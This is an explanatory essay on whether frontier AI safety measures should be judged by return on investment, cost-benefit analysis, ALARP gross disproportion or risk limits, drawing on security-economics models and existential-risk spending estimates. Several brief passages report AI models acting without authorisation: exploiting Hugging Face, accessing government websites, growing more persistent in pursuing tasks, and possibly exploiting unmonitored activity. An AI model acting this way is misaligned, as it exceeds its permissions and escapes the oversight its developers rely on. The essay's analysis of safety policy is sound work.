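# Should frontier AI safety measures be justified by cost-benefit or by gross disproportion?

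## The question and the four decision rules

The handful of companies that build frontier AI have to decide, for each model, which safety precautions to take and which to leave out because they cost too much. Regulators face the same question when they decide how much they can reasonably demand of those companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

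Suppose one of these companies has finished training a model, and its tests leave open a small chance that the model could help someone carry out an attack that kills thousands of people. The company could add extra monitoring, which would use a lot of computing power and block some harmless requests. It could delay the release for three months and keep working on the model. Or it could release the model as it is, and most likely nothing terrible would happen. Both precautions have a definite cost, and both reduce a chance of disaster that was already small.

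OpenAI faced choices of this sort twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. A model with such capabilities, as OpenAI's statement describes them, could devise and execute "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. The company slowed Astra's development and added testing and security. On 28 September it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

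Taken literally, a safety bar is a rule that a model can't be released until it meets the bar, however large the losses from the delay. Three other rules would weigh those losses against the safety gained, each in a different way.

### Safety measures and what they cost

A safety measure is anything a developer does to lower the risk from an AI system, including delaying or withholding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) groups measures by where they act. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to behave differently, or put monitors and filters around it. Other measures act on the wider ecosystem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups measures by stage. It lists sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally,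 and protection against misuse after public release.

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check the traffic into and out of its Claude models and block dangerous exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs, and its successor, about a year later, adds roughly 1%. OpenAI has a newer monitoring system that watches for unauthorised actions by the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts its cost at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. The drop in Anthropic's figures shows that the cost of a safeguard isn't fixed, and one that looks too expensive one year may be cheap the next if someone has had a reason to work on it.

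Refusing harmless requests also counts against a safety measure, because it burdens users. Anthropic's first classifiers made Claude refuse about one extra harmless request in every 260. The later version lowered that rate to one in 2,000.

Staff time and delay are harder to price. OpenAI reports "substantial engineering work" on its research environments, a two-week pause in one kind of training, and a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. When the monitoring system raises its highest alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Some of these costs can reach customers as higher prices, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the company as absorbing the monitoring bill while not expecting to make a profit until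 at least 2030.

Delay also means lost sales, but perhaps fewer than a company would claim. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, covers a similar problem. An oil company that stops a platform to fit a safety device still has the oil in the field, so it may count interest on the postponed income and some operating costs, but not the whole value of the oil. If an AI model is delayed by three months, some customers will still be there and others will have gone to a rival, so only some of the sales are lost.

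### Probability, benefit and what remains

Risk has two parts. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines it as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of those effects. A few further terms build on this:

- Probability is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period. A plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding over 25 years.
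- Expected benefit (B) is the fall in the probability of a harm, multiplied by the size of that harm in money. A measure that cuts the chance of a £1 billion harm from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 has an expected benefit of £200,000.
- The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one expected death, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.
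- Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. In the £1 billion example it is the remaining 1 in 10,000.

HSE's checklist combines most of these in an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The annual chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's value of £1,336,800 per death (a 2003 figure, which also covers lost output and medical costs), the expected cost of the deaths is 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25, or £6,684. Injuries bring the total to £9,283, which is the whole expected benefit of making the explosion impossible. The total is small because the harm, about £37 million, is multiplied by its 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's life.

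Eliminating a risk altogether is rarely an option. HSE says some risk always remains unless the activity stops, which for an AI developer would mean withholding the model.

The probability that matters for B is the one the developer can change. If an attacker could do the same damage with a search engine or a competitor's model, a safeguard on this model prevents less harm than it seems to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore separates baseline harm, which would occur without AI, from the additional harm that AI enables, and applies the distinction to misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The risk that a system adds to what existing tools and rival systems already make possible is usually called marginal risk.

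### The four rules

C is the cost of a measure in money, time and trouble. G is the gain the developer itself can expect from the measure, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. DF is the disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a regulator would call the disproportion gross. L is a risk limit, a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, whatever the cost of staying below it.

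| Rule | Test | Whose gains and losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment (ROI) | Adopt if G > C | The company's |
| Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) | Adopt if B > C | Everyone's |
| Gross disproportion | Adopt unless C > DF × B | The public's and workers' safety, against the company's cost |
| Risk limit | Bring risk below L or do not proceed | Those exposed to the risk; cost does not enter |

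Companies ordinarily judge an investment by its return on investment (ROI), which is (G − C) / C, where G is the company's gain and C is its outlay. ROI is positive whenever G exceeds C. HSE's checklist lists what a company could lose in a major accident (reputation, share price, customers, market share) and notes that these losses can weigh heavily in decisions to invest in safer technology. HSE does not require companies to consider these losses, and avoiding them does not count as part of the safety benefit.

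CBA counts society's gain instead of the company's. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* treats it as a way to find out how much society wants to spend on preventing deaths and other harms when resources are limited. According to the guidance, consistent use of the resulting values is likely to increase spending in some areas and curb it where the benefits do not justify the costs.

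The gross disproportion test weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety. It is the core of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the British standard to which companies must reduce risks, and goes back to a court judgment of 1949. HSE gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Between those extremes, the DF sets how far costs can exceed benefits before they are grossly disproportionate. HSE says only that it starts at 1 and rises with the size of the risk. For the chemical plant, HSE thinks a DF above 10 unlikely, so the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000 on a benefit worth £9,283, whereas under CBA the owner could stop at £9,283.

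With a DF of 1 the two tests look like the same calculation, but they still differ in who bears the burden of proof and which costs count. Under CBA a measure needs a case in its favour, whereas under ALARP the duty holder, the company legally responsible for controlling the risk, must adopt the measure unless it can show gross disproportion. When nobody can estimate B with any confidence, the measure therefore tends to be adopted under ALARP but not under CBA. HSE also lets a duty holder count only the costs it bears itself. If an AI system refuses a biologist's harmless question, a full CBA would include the biologist's loss, but an ALARP assessment on HSE's terms would not.

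The inequality in the table simplifies ALARP. HSE warns that "there is no simple formula" for computing it, and most decisions are based on relevant good practice, the established precautions that HSE accepts as the starting point for compliance.

A risk limit applies to the level of risk left when all the measures are in place, whereas the other three rules apply to the change that one measure makes. As an illustration, not a recommendation, Buhl and colleagues describe a limit under which a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million a year. A developer whose system posed unacceptable risk would have to add safeguards or stop, even if the next safeguard cost far more than it was worth by any other test. If the risk were below the limit, the limit alone would give the developer no reason to do more.

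AI companies already use something like this. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the frameworks that companies have published since, in which certain capabilities trigger mandatory steps such as a pause in deployment. Most of these thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. A capability threshold is a limit on risk only to the extent that someone has worked out how the capability affects the likelihood of harm.

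A company or regulator can combine rules. For example, Ziosi and colleagues describe ALARP as including a band of intolerable risk, which cannot be accepted however much it would cost to reduce.

### Why AI is a hard case

HSE's casualty values are based partly on studies of road accidents, and its worked example is a single plant with a known process and a fixed lifetime. Frontier AI differs from both in ways that make all four rules harder to apply.

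The harm may be catastrophic or irreversible. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic" for damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Worse outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to compensate and no chance to correct the mistake. When the harm is this large, even a tiny reduction in its probability has a large expected benefit. At £2 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to £16,000 trillion, so a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion has an expected benefit of £16 million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that if the severity of an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite, even a negligible chance of one overwhelms an ordinary risk assessment. The paper offers ALARP as a remedy, but an infinite B multiplied by a DF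 is still infinite, so ALARP's arithmetic would require every measure that lowered the risk at all. Any relief therefore has to come from the judgement and good practice in ALARP.

There is also little accident history. Even for industrial plants, HSE expects the frequency and severity of major accidents to be uncertain, and says that some inputs to a CBA may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Nuclear engineers can break a rare accident down into component failures and trace how they combine. Ziosi and colleagues find that such modelling is at an early stage for frontier AI, that historical data are sparse or absent for the rare and severe harms, and that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control over an AI system. Incidents do occur. OpenAI tightened its research security after its models exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Beaumont reports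 that AI agents accessed government websites without authorisation. Such events are evidence of how models behave, but much weaker evidence of how often that behaviour would end in mass harm, and the next model may behave differently.

Finally, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues describe a case in which criminals use AI to write malware and convincing phishing messages, then hold small businesses to ransom. Those businesses may never have been the AI developer's customers, and their losses do not appear in its accounts unless a court or a statute makes it pay. Buhl and colleagues similarly exclude the developer's own legal, financial and reputational risks from their definition of risks to society, because those are a different quantity. G can therefore be a small fraction of B, while the company itself pays for the computing and the engineers. Caution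 also harms some outsiders, because delaying a model deprives people who would have benefited from it, and the developer's accounts show only the part of that loss that those people would have paid to avoid.

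## Safety spending justified by return on investment

A security manager competes for money with every other department, and most of them can show what they earn. Security earns nothing because its purpose is to prevent losses, so ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, treats the prevented losses as the return. If a manager can show that €25,000 of software will save the company €60,000 a year, the board can compare the purchase with other investments, such as a new warehouse, and is more likely to pay for it.

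Such figures also help a manager choose between security measures. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, point out that organisations have finite resources, so money spent protecting one database can't also protect another. If every option has a monetary value, the manager can rank them and begin with the most productive. Gelbstein (2015), in *Return on Security Investment*, reports that managers frequently ask for these calculations, although using them in security is controversial. Gelbstein advises practitioners to prepare one that wins the resources without damaging their credibility.

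### The commercial case for AI safety

The safety team at an AI developer can argue in the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which meant disclosing its risks to investors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that a severe AI incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and damage to customer trust. A measure that makes such an incident less likely therefore has a return for the company, even without counting the benefit to the public.

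Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers who document their safety work thoroughly can also reduce their exposure to liability and gain a competitive advantage. American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, not only by what is customary, so a developer that ignores a voluntary safety standard may have to explain why to a judge. The evidence comes from other industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that well-documented governance can reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. AI developers would benefit in the same way only if courts and insurers can tell which ones are careful.

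The evidence that safety wins customers is weaker. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey from the first half of 2026 of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Respondents' leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%), though Futurum also sees buyers paying more attention to reliability and security. Buyers have good reason to pay extra for a model that won't leak their data, but much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

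Some safety measures drive customers away. Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm", and that customers might delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic also told investors that holding a model back for more testing could affect its competitive position. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) thinks safety will most likely remain a competitive constraint on the company. A developer guided only by return on investment would readily pay to prevent data leaks, but it might never adopt a restriction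 that would lose it a large customer.

### Annual loss expectancy and return on security investment

The usual calculation begins with the annual loss expectancy (ALE), the amount a company can expect to lose each year from one kind of incident:

ALE = incidents per year × loss per incident

The loss per incident includes indirect costs, so it varies widely between companies. In ENISA's example, a stolen laptop costs one organisation €2,000, the price of the machine. Another organisation, which handles highly sensitive information, puts the loss at €100,000 because the theft would hurt its image and chances of winning contracts.

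Return on security investment (ROSI) then compares the loss avoided with the cost of avoiding it:

ROSI = (ALE × share of the loss prevented − cost) / cost

ENISA calculates the return on security investment (ROSI) for a fictional company, Acme, which suffers five virus attacks a year at about €15,000 each, for an annual loss expectancy (ALE) of €75,000. Antivirus software that blocks 80% of the attacks would save €60,000 a year and cost €25,000, so ROSI is (60,000 − 25,000) / 25,000, or 140%. This is ordinary ROI with the avoided loss counted as the gain, G.

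### The Gordon-Loeb model

A positive ROSI shows that a purchase is worth making, but not how much the company should spend altogether. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model to answer that question. It works as follows:

1. A company holds some valuable information, such as a customer list. The chance of an attack is t, and a successful attack costs the company λ. Gordon and Loeb multiply these to get L, the potential loss.
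2. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. The expected loss is therefore vL.
3. The company spends an amount z on extra security, which lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v).
4. The benefit is the fall in expected loss, [v − S(z, v)] × L. Subtracting z gives the net benefit.
5. The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

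Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security makes information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money makes it perfectly safe.

In a simplified example from Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, a manufacturer has a database worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach. They assume that spending z million dollars divides this chance by 1 + z. The first million halves it to 10% and saves $10 million. The second million saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million. The company stops there because a fifth million would save only about $670,000. The $4 million as a whole still has a return on security investment (ROSI) of 300%, so a high ROSI on the existing budget is no reason to enlarge it.

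The model is best known for Gordon and Loeb's proof that, for two families of the function S, the optimal amount to spend is at most 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The reason is easiest to see in the family where every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−kz), with k measuring how effective the spending is. Let x be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents, which is kvL. If x is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. If x is larger, the best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x) / x. This share is small when x is just above 1, because security barely pays for itself, and when x is very large, because a little money removes nearly all the risk. It peaks when x equals e, about 2.72, where the company spends 37% of its original expected loss on security, still expects to lose another 37%, and is better off by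 the remaining 26%.

In the same family, k falls as the information becomes more vulnerable, so extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. With one set of figures and a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only when the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved the 37% cap for every S that is log-convex in z, meaning that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Many real measures break this condition. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), considers a threat that a company can eliminate completely for a fixed sum. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. Willemson shows that optimal spending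 can then come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss while meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. If one technical condition on the smoothness of S is relaxed, it can approach 100%. In that extreme case, every dollar prevents almost the same amount of loss until the threat is gone, so if any spending is worthwhile, it remains worthwhile until the threat is eliminated.

*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews further counterexamples that Kjell Hausken published in 2006. Some drop the assumption of diminishing returns. If early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot, the best amount to spend can jump from zero to a large sum, and can exceed 37% of the expected loss. AI safeguards may often follow this pattern. A monitoring system that covers half of a model's activity could be worth much less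 than half as much as a complete one, because an attacker, or the model itself, can use the unmonitored half.

Krutilla and colleagues also question the model's use of a single period, which in effect counts the whole cost of security against one period's savings. Software and trained staff remain useful for longer. If a company needs a 10% return and its security assets lose 20% of their value each year, a dollar of assets has to prevent only 30 cents of loss a year to be worth having. Accounting for the assets' longer life raises the efficient level of protection.

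More broadly, Willemson argues that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes a real case. The cap holds for certain functions, and nobody has shown that frontier AI safeguards follow them. Gordon and Loeb themselves exclude catastrophic losses from the model.

### Losses that are hard to estimate

Costs are fairly easy to predict, but the other inputs to ROSI are estimates that nobody can check directly afterwards. If Acme buys the software and has few incidents that year, it can't be sure whether the software worked or fewer attackers tried. For common incidents, a company can base its estimates on its own history. ENISA suggests that a website with six denial-of-service attacks in five years should assume 1.2 a year, which is better than using a percentage from a vendor's study. It also suggests judging an emergency response team by comparing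 what past incidents cost with the team's help to what they would have cost without it. An AI developer could do the same for account theft or routine fraud, but it has no series of past catastrophes to compare.

The formula gives almost no guidance when losses are rare. ENISA reprints an example from the security expert Bruce Schneier about protecting a chlorine plant against a terrorist attack. A deadly explosion might cost the company anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, and the annual odds might be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Depending on the guesses, the company could justify spending anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year. ENISA warns that people can easily manipulate ROSI to justify a decision.

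More careful modelling can remove some of these errors. FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* criticises the standard ROSI formula for repeating mistakes that other professions have corrected. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts, whereas Gordon and Loeb held the threat constant. This helps a company with a long record of attacks, but it helps much less with Schneier's chlorine plant, where the frequency of the disaster is unknown.

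Another weakness is that ALE reduces every risk to an average. Five €15,000 attacks a year have an ALE of €75,000, and so does a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing €75 million. Acme could pay for the small attacks out of its ordinary budget, whereas the large loss might close the company. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average, and accept that this is unrealistic for immense losses. A risk-averse company would spend more, but their model doesn't quantify how much more.

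Insurance deals with part of this problem. The company pays a fixed yearly premium instead of bearing a small chance of ruin, and if the insurer offers a discount for good safeguards, the company can see that return in its accounts. But insurance can also replace spending on safety. Krutilla and colleagues describe a version of the Gordon-Loeb model in which a company can buy both insurance and security, and in some cases its best choice is to buy only insurance, which protects it financially but doesn't make an attack less likely.

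The assumed effectiveness of a measure can matter as much as the size of the loss. If Acme's software blocks 40% of attacks instead of 80%, its ROSI falls from 140% to 20%. Below about 33%, the purchase loses money. A company can test effectiveness more easily than the probability of a disaster. AI developers can pay people to try to get past a safeguard and count how often they succeed. But such a test only measures the attacks the testers thought of, and real attackers adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* addresses this by including an attacker, left out by Gordon and Loeb, who also makes rational economic decisions. To use such a model, the company has to estimate what the attacker wants and can afford.

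### Losses the company does not bear

Even with better estimates of its own losses, a company that followed its ROSI figures perfectly would spend too little from society's point of view, because those figures leave out everyone else's losses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) says that harm to outsiders may lead private companies to underinvest in cybersecurity, and calls this underinvestment rational.

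In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include harm to outsiders, which makes the cap 37% of the company's and outsiders' combined expected loss. Krutilla and colleagues report that this cap passes 100% of the company's own expected loss once the outside harm is at least 1.72 times that loss. At that point the combined loss is 2.72 times the company's share, and 37% of 2.72 is about 1. If a company expects to lose $1 million and outsiders expect to lose $3 million, the cap is about $370,000 counting only the company's loss and about $1.47 million counting both. The extension shows how much the company's calculation can leave out, but it gives the company no financial reason to pay the difference.

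Liability law can give a company a financial reason to spend on safety by making it pay for the harm it causes. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. They also note that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems. Under such a rule, a developer would have to count many outside losses as its own, so safeguards against misuse would start to bring a return. Progress toward such rules has been uneven, and the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

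A company can also choose to look beyond its own returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty permits spending with no commercial return but doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. Publishing those risks would make them easier to see, but the company still wouldn't bear their cost.

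Even perfect liability has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, since it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would prevent more than three times its cost in expected harm, but buying it would leave the company at least $200 million a year worse off on average.

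Victims might recover even less than the company was worth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. Its owners could also lose the value of their shares, which gives them another reason to avoid a disaster, but that lost value can't be used to compensate victims.

One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance for more than they could pay themselves. The insurer would then have money at stake before any accident, and could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Nuclear power already uses this approach, but in the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues say this ensures quick compensation, but point out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. The gap between insurance and harm could be wider for AI. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that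 no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers can also go bankrupt, so a premium can reflect only the damage the insurer could pay for.

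## Safety spending justified by its net benefit to society

Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) includes losses that a company can leave others to bear. Economists defend it mainly by arguing that money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) borrows an example from Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, of a regulation that would save ten lives a year for 40 years and cost $100 billion, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that a country willing to pay this should also be willing to pay an extra $48,077 per car for cars that cut the buyer's risk of death by 5%, which few buyers would do. If other safety measures could save lives at $10 million each, the same $100 billion would save 10,000 people instead of 400.

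A common measure also exposes judgements that would otherwise stay hidden. A regulator that rejects a safeguard costing $5 million per expected death prevented has implicitly decided that preventing a death isn't worth $5 million. If it then requires another safeguard costing $50 million per expected death prevented, it will struggle to defend both decisions.

CBA also counts the benefits people lose when a safety measure slows AI down. Some opponents of regulation base their argument on these losses. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus that it poses an existential risk. But CBA doesn't require a consensus, because it weights each harm by its probability. A 1% chance of a harm counts as 1% of that harm, so a disputed risk can still outweigh a near-certain benefit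 if the harm is large enough.

### How a regulator carries out a CBA

American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, under an order from President Clinton that Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, describes. The White House's Office of Management and Budget oversees the work. Its instructions are in a document called Circular A-4, first issued in 2003. An agency that wanted to make AI developers monitor their models for misuse would go through roughly these steps:

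1. Explain why the market won't solve the problem. Here the reason would be that misuse mostly hurts people who aren't the developer's customers.
2. Forecast the baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. If half the developers would install monitoring anyway, the agency leaves their costs and benefits out.
3. List the options, such as monitoring all traffic, monitoring only dangerous subjects, or doing nothing.
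4. Put a money value on the effects of each option. For deaths avoided, US agencies mostly derive the value of a statistical life from wages. In Viscusi's example, workers receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, which puts the value at $9.1 million.
5. Discount future effects, because money available today could earn a return and because people prefer to have benefits sooner.
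6. Change the uncertain inputs, one at a time or all together, to see whether the answer changes. This is sensitivity analysis.

If nobody can estimate the benefit, the agency can work out how large it would need to be to justify the cost. Suppose the monitoring rule costs $100 million a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster. Its break-even probability, the reduction in the disaster's annual probability at which the benefit equals the cost, is 1 in 10,000. Someone still has to judge whether monitoring would achieve that reduction, but that is easier than estimating how likely the disaster is.

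The discount rate can determine the result when benefits are distant. The 2003 Circular has agencies use 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 billion in ten years is worth $744 million today at 3% and $508 million at 7%. If the benefit is a century away, it is worth $52 million at 3% and about $1.2 million at 7%.

In November 2023 the budget office replaced Circular A-4 with a longer version. According to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version lowered the discount rate to 2% and included guidance on how to analyse who gains and who loses, and on when agencies could count effects outside the United States. It had applied to proposed rules for less than a year when the White House withdrew it in January 2025. The 2003 version is the guiding document again, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect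 the Advances in Scholarship*. Agencies must still do these analyses, but the requirement is contested. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant that the required analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and benefit rules.

The 2003 Circular has agencies focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. Agencies assessing an American rule that would prevent a global AI disaster would therefore fully count only about 4% of the people it saved.

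British practice differs in several ways. The UK government discounts at 3.5%, which Cordes breaks down into 1.5% for impatience and 2% for economic growth, since an extra pound matters less to richer people. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) also tells officials to assess how worried the public is, and why, alongside the experts' estimate of the risk. People tend to worry more about risks that are unfamiliar, poorly understood or unfairly distributed, and AI arguably fits all three. The guidance says that numbers should "aid and not supplant judgment", and that a lack of conclusive evidence shouldn't block proportionate action against a serious threat. It also leaves stricter legal tests such as ALARP in force.

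Both documents are written for governments. An AI company deciding on its own safeguards has no duty to follow either.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to ask how much a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The simplest version of his calculation starts with the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value preventing one expected death. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. Jones points out that this is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000.

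The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removes only a tenth of the risk, the benefit is $10,000, and if the safety research fails, there is no benefit.

Jones's full model allows for this. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The chance that it does is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

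where x is the amount spent, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. The person should keep spending until a dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. As spending rises, there is less removable risk left and each dollar of lost consumption hurts more, so the best amount is well below the full value of the lives at stake.

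As safety spending rises, the removable part of the risk shrinks in the same way as the chance of a breach in Gordon and Loeb's exponential example. In both cases, it is best to spend nothing if the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit.

In Jones's central case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That is about 1.6 years of GDP in total, and it eliminates two-thirds of the removable part, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

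| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| There are 20 years to prepare | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

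More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. At 80% effectiveness, the country needs to spend less than in the central case because the early spending has already removed most of the risk that spending can remove.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%. In the central case, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making the spending a fifth as effective reduces the best level to zero.

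The 8.1% average depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, and the simulations treat every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99% as equally likely. The firmer conclusion is that if the risk is around 1% and spending can remove a fair part of it, the right budget is very large. Jones told Gilson (2026) that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

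Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the lowest estimates of it among AI experts. But their comparison assumes that the spending guarantees a good outcome, so their figure is more comparable to Jones's $100,000 than to the estimate from the full model. A real safety programme would be worth less because it couldn't guarantee that outcome.

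### Preventing catastrophes for people alive today

Arguments for spending heavily on existential risk often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Jones's central case gives those people no weight, and neither does the argument of Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They apply ordinary American CBA to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters:

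1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the package would lower its probability over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. For 330 million Americans, the package therefore prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
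3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, this comes to $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion.

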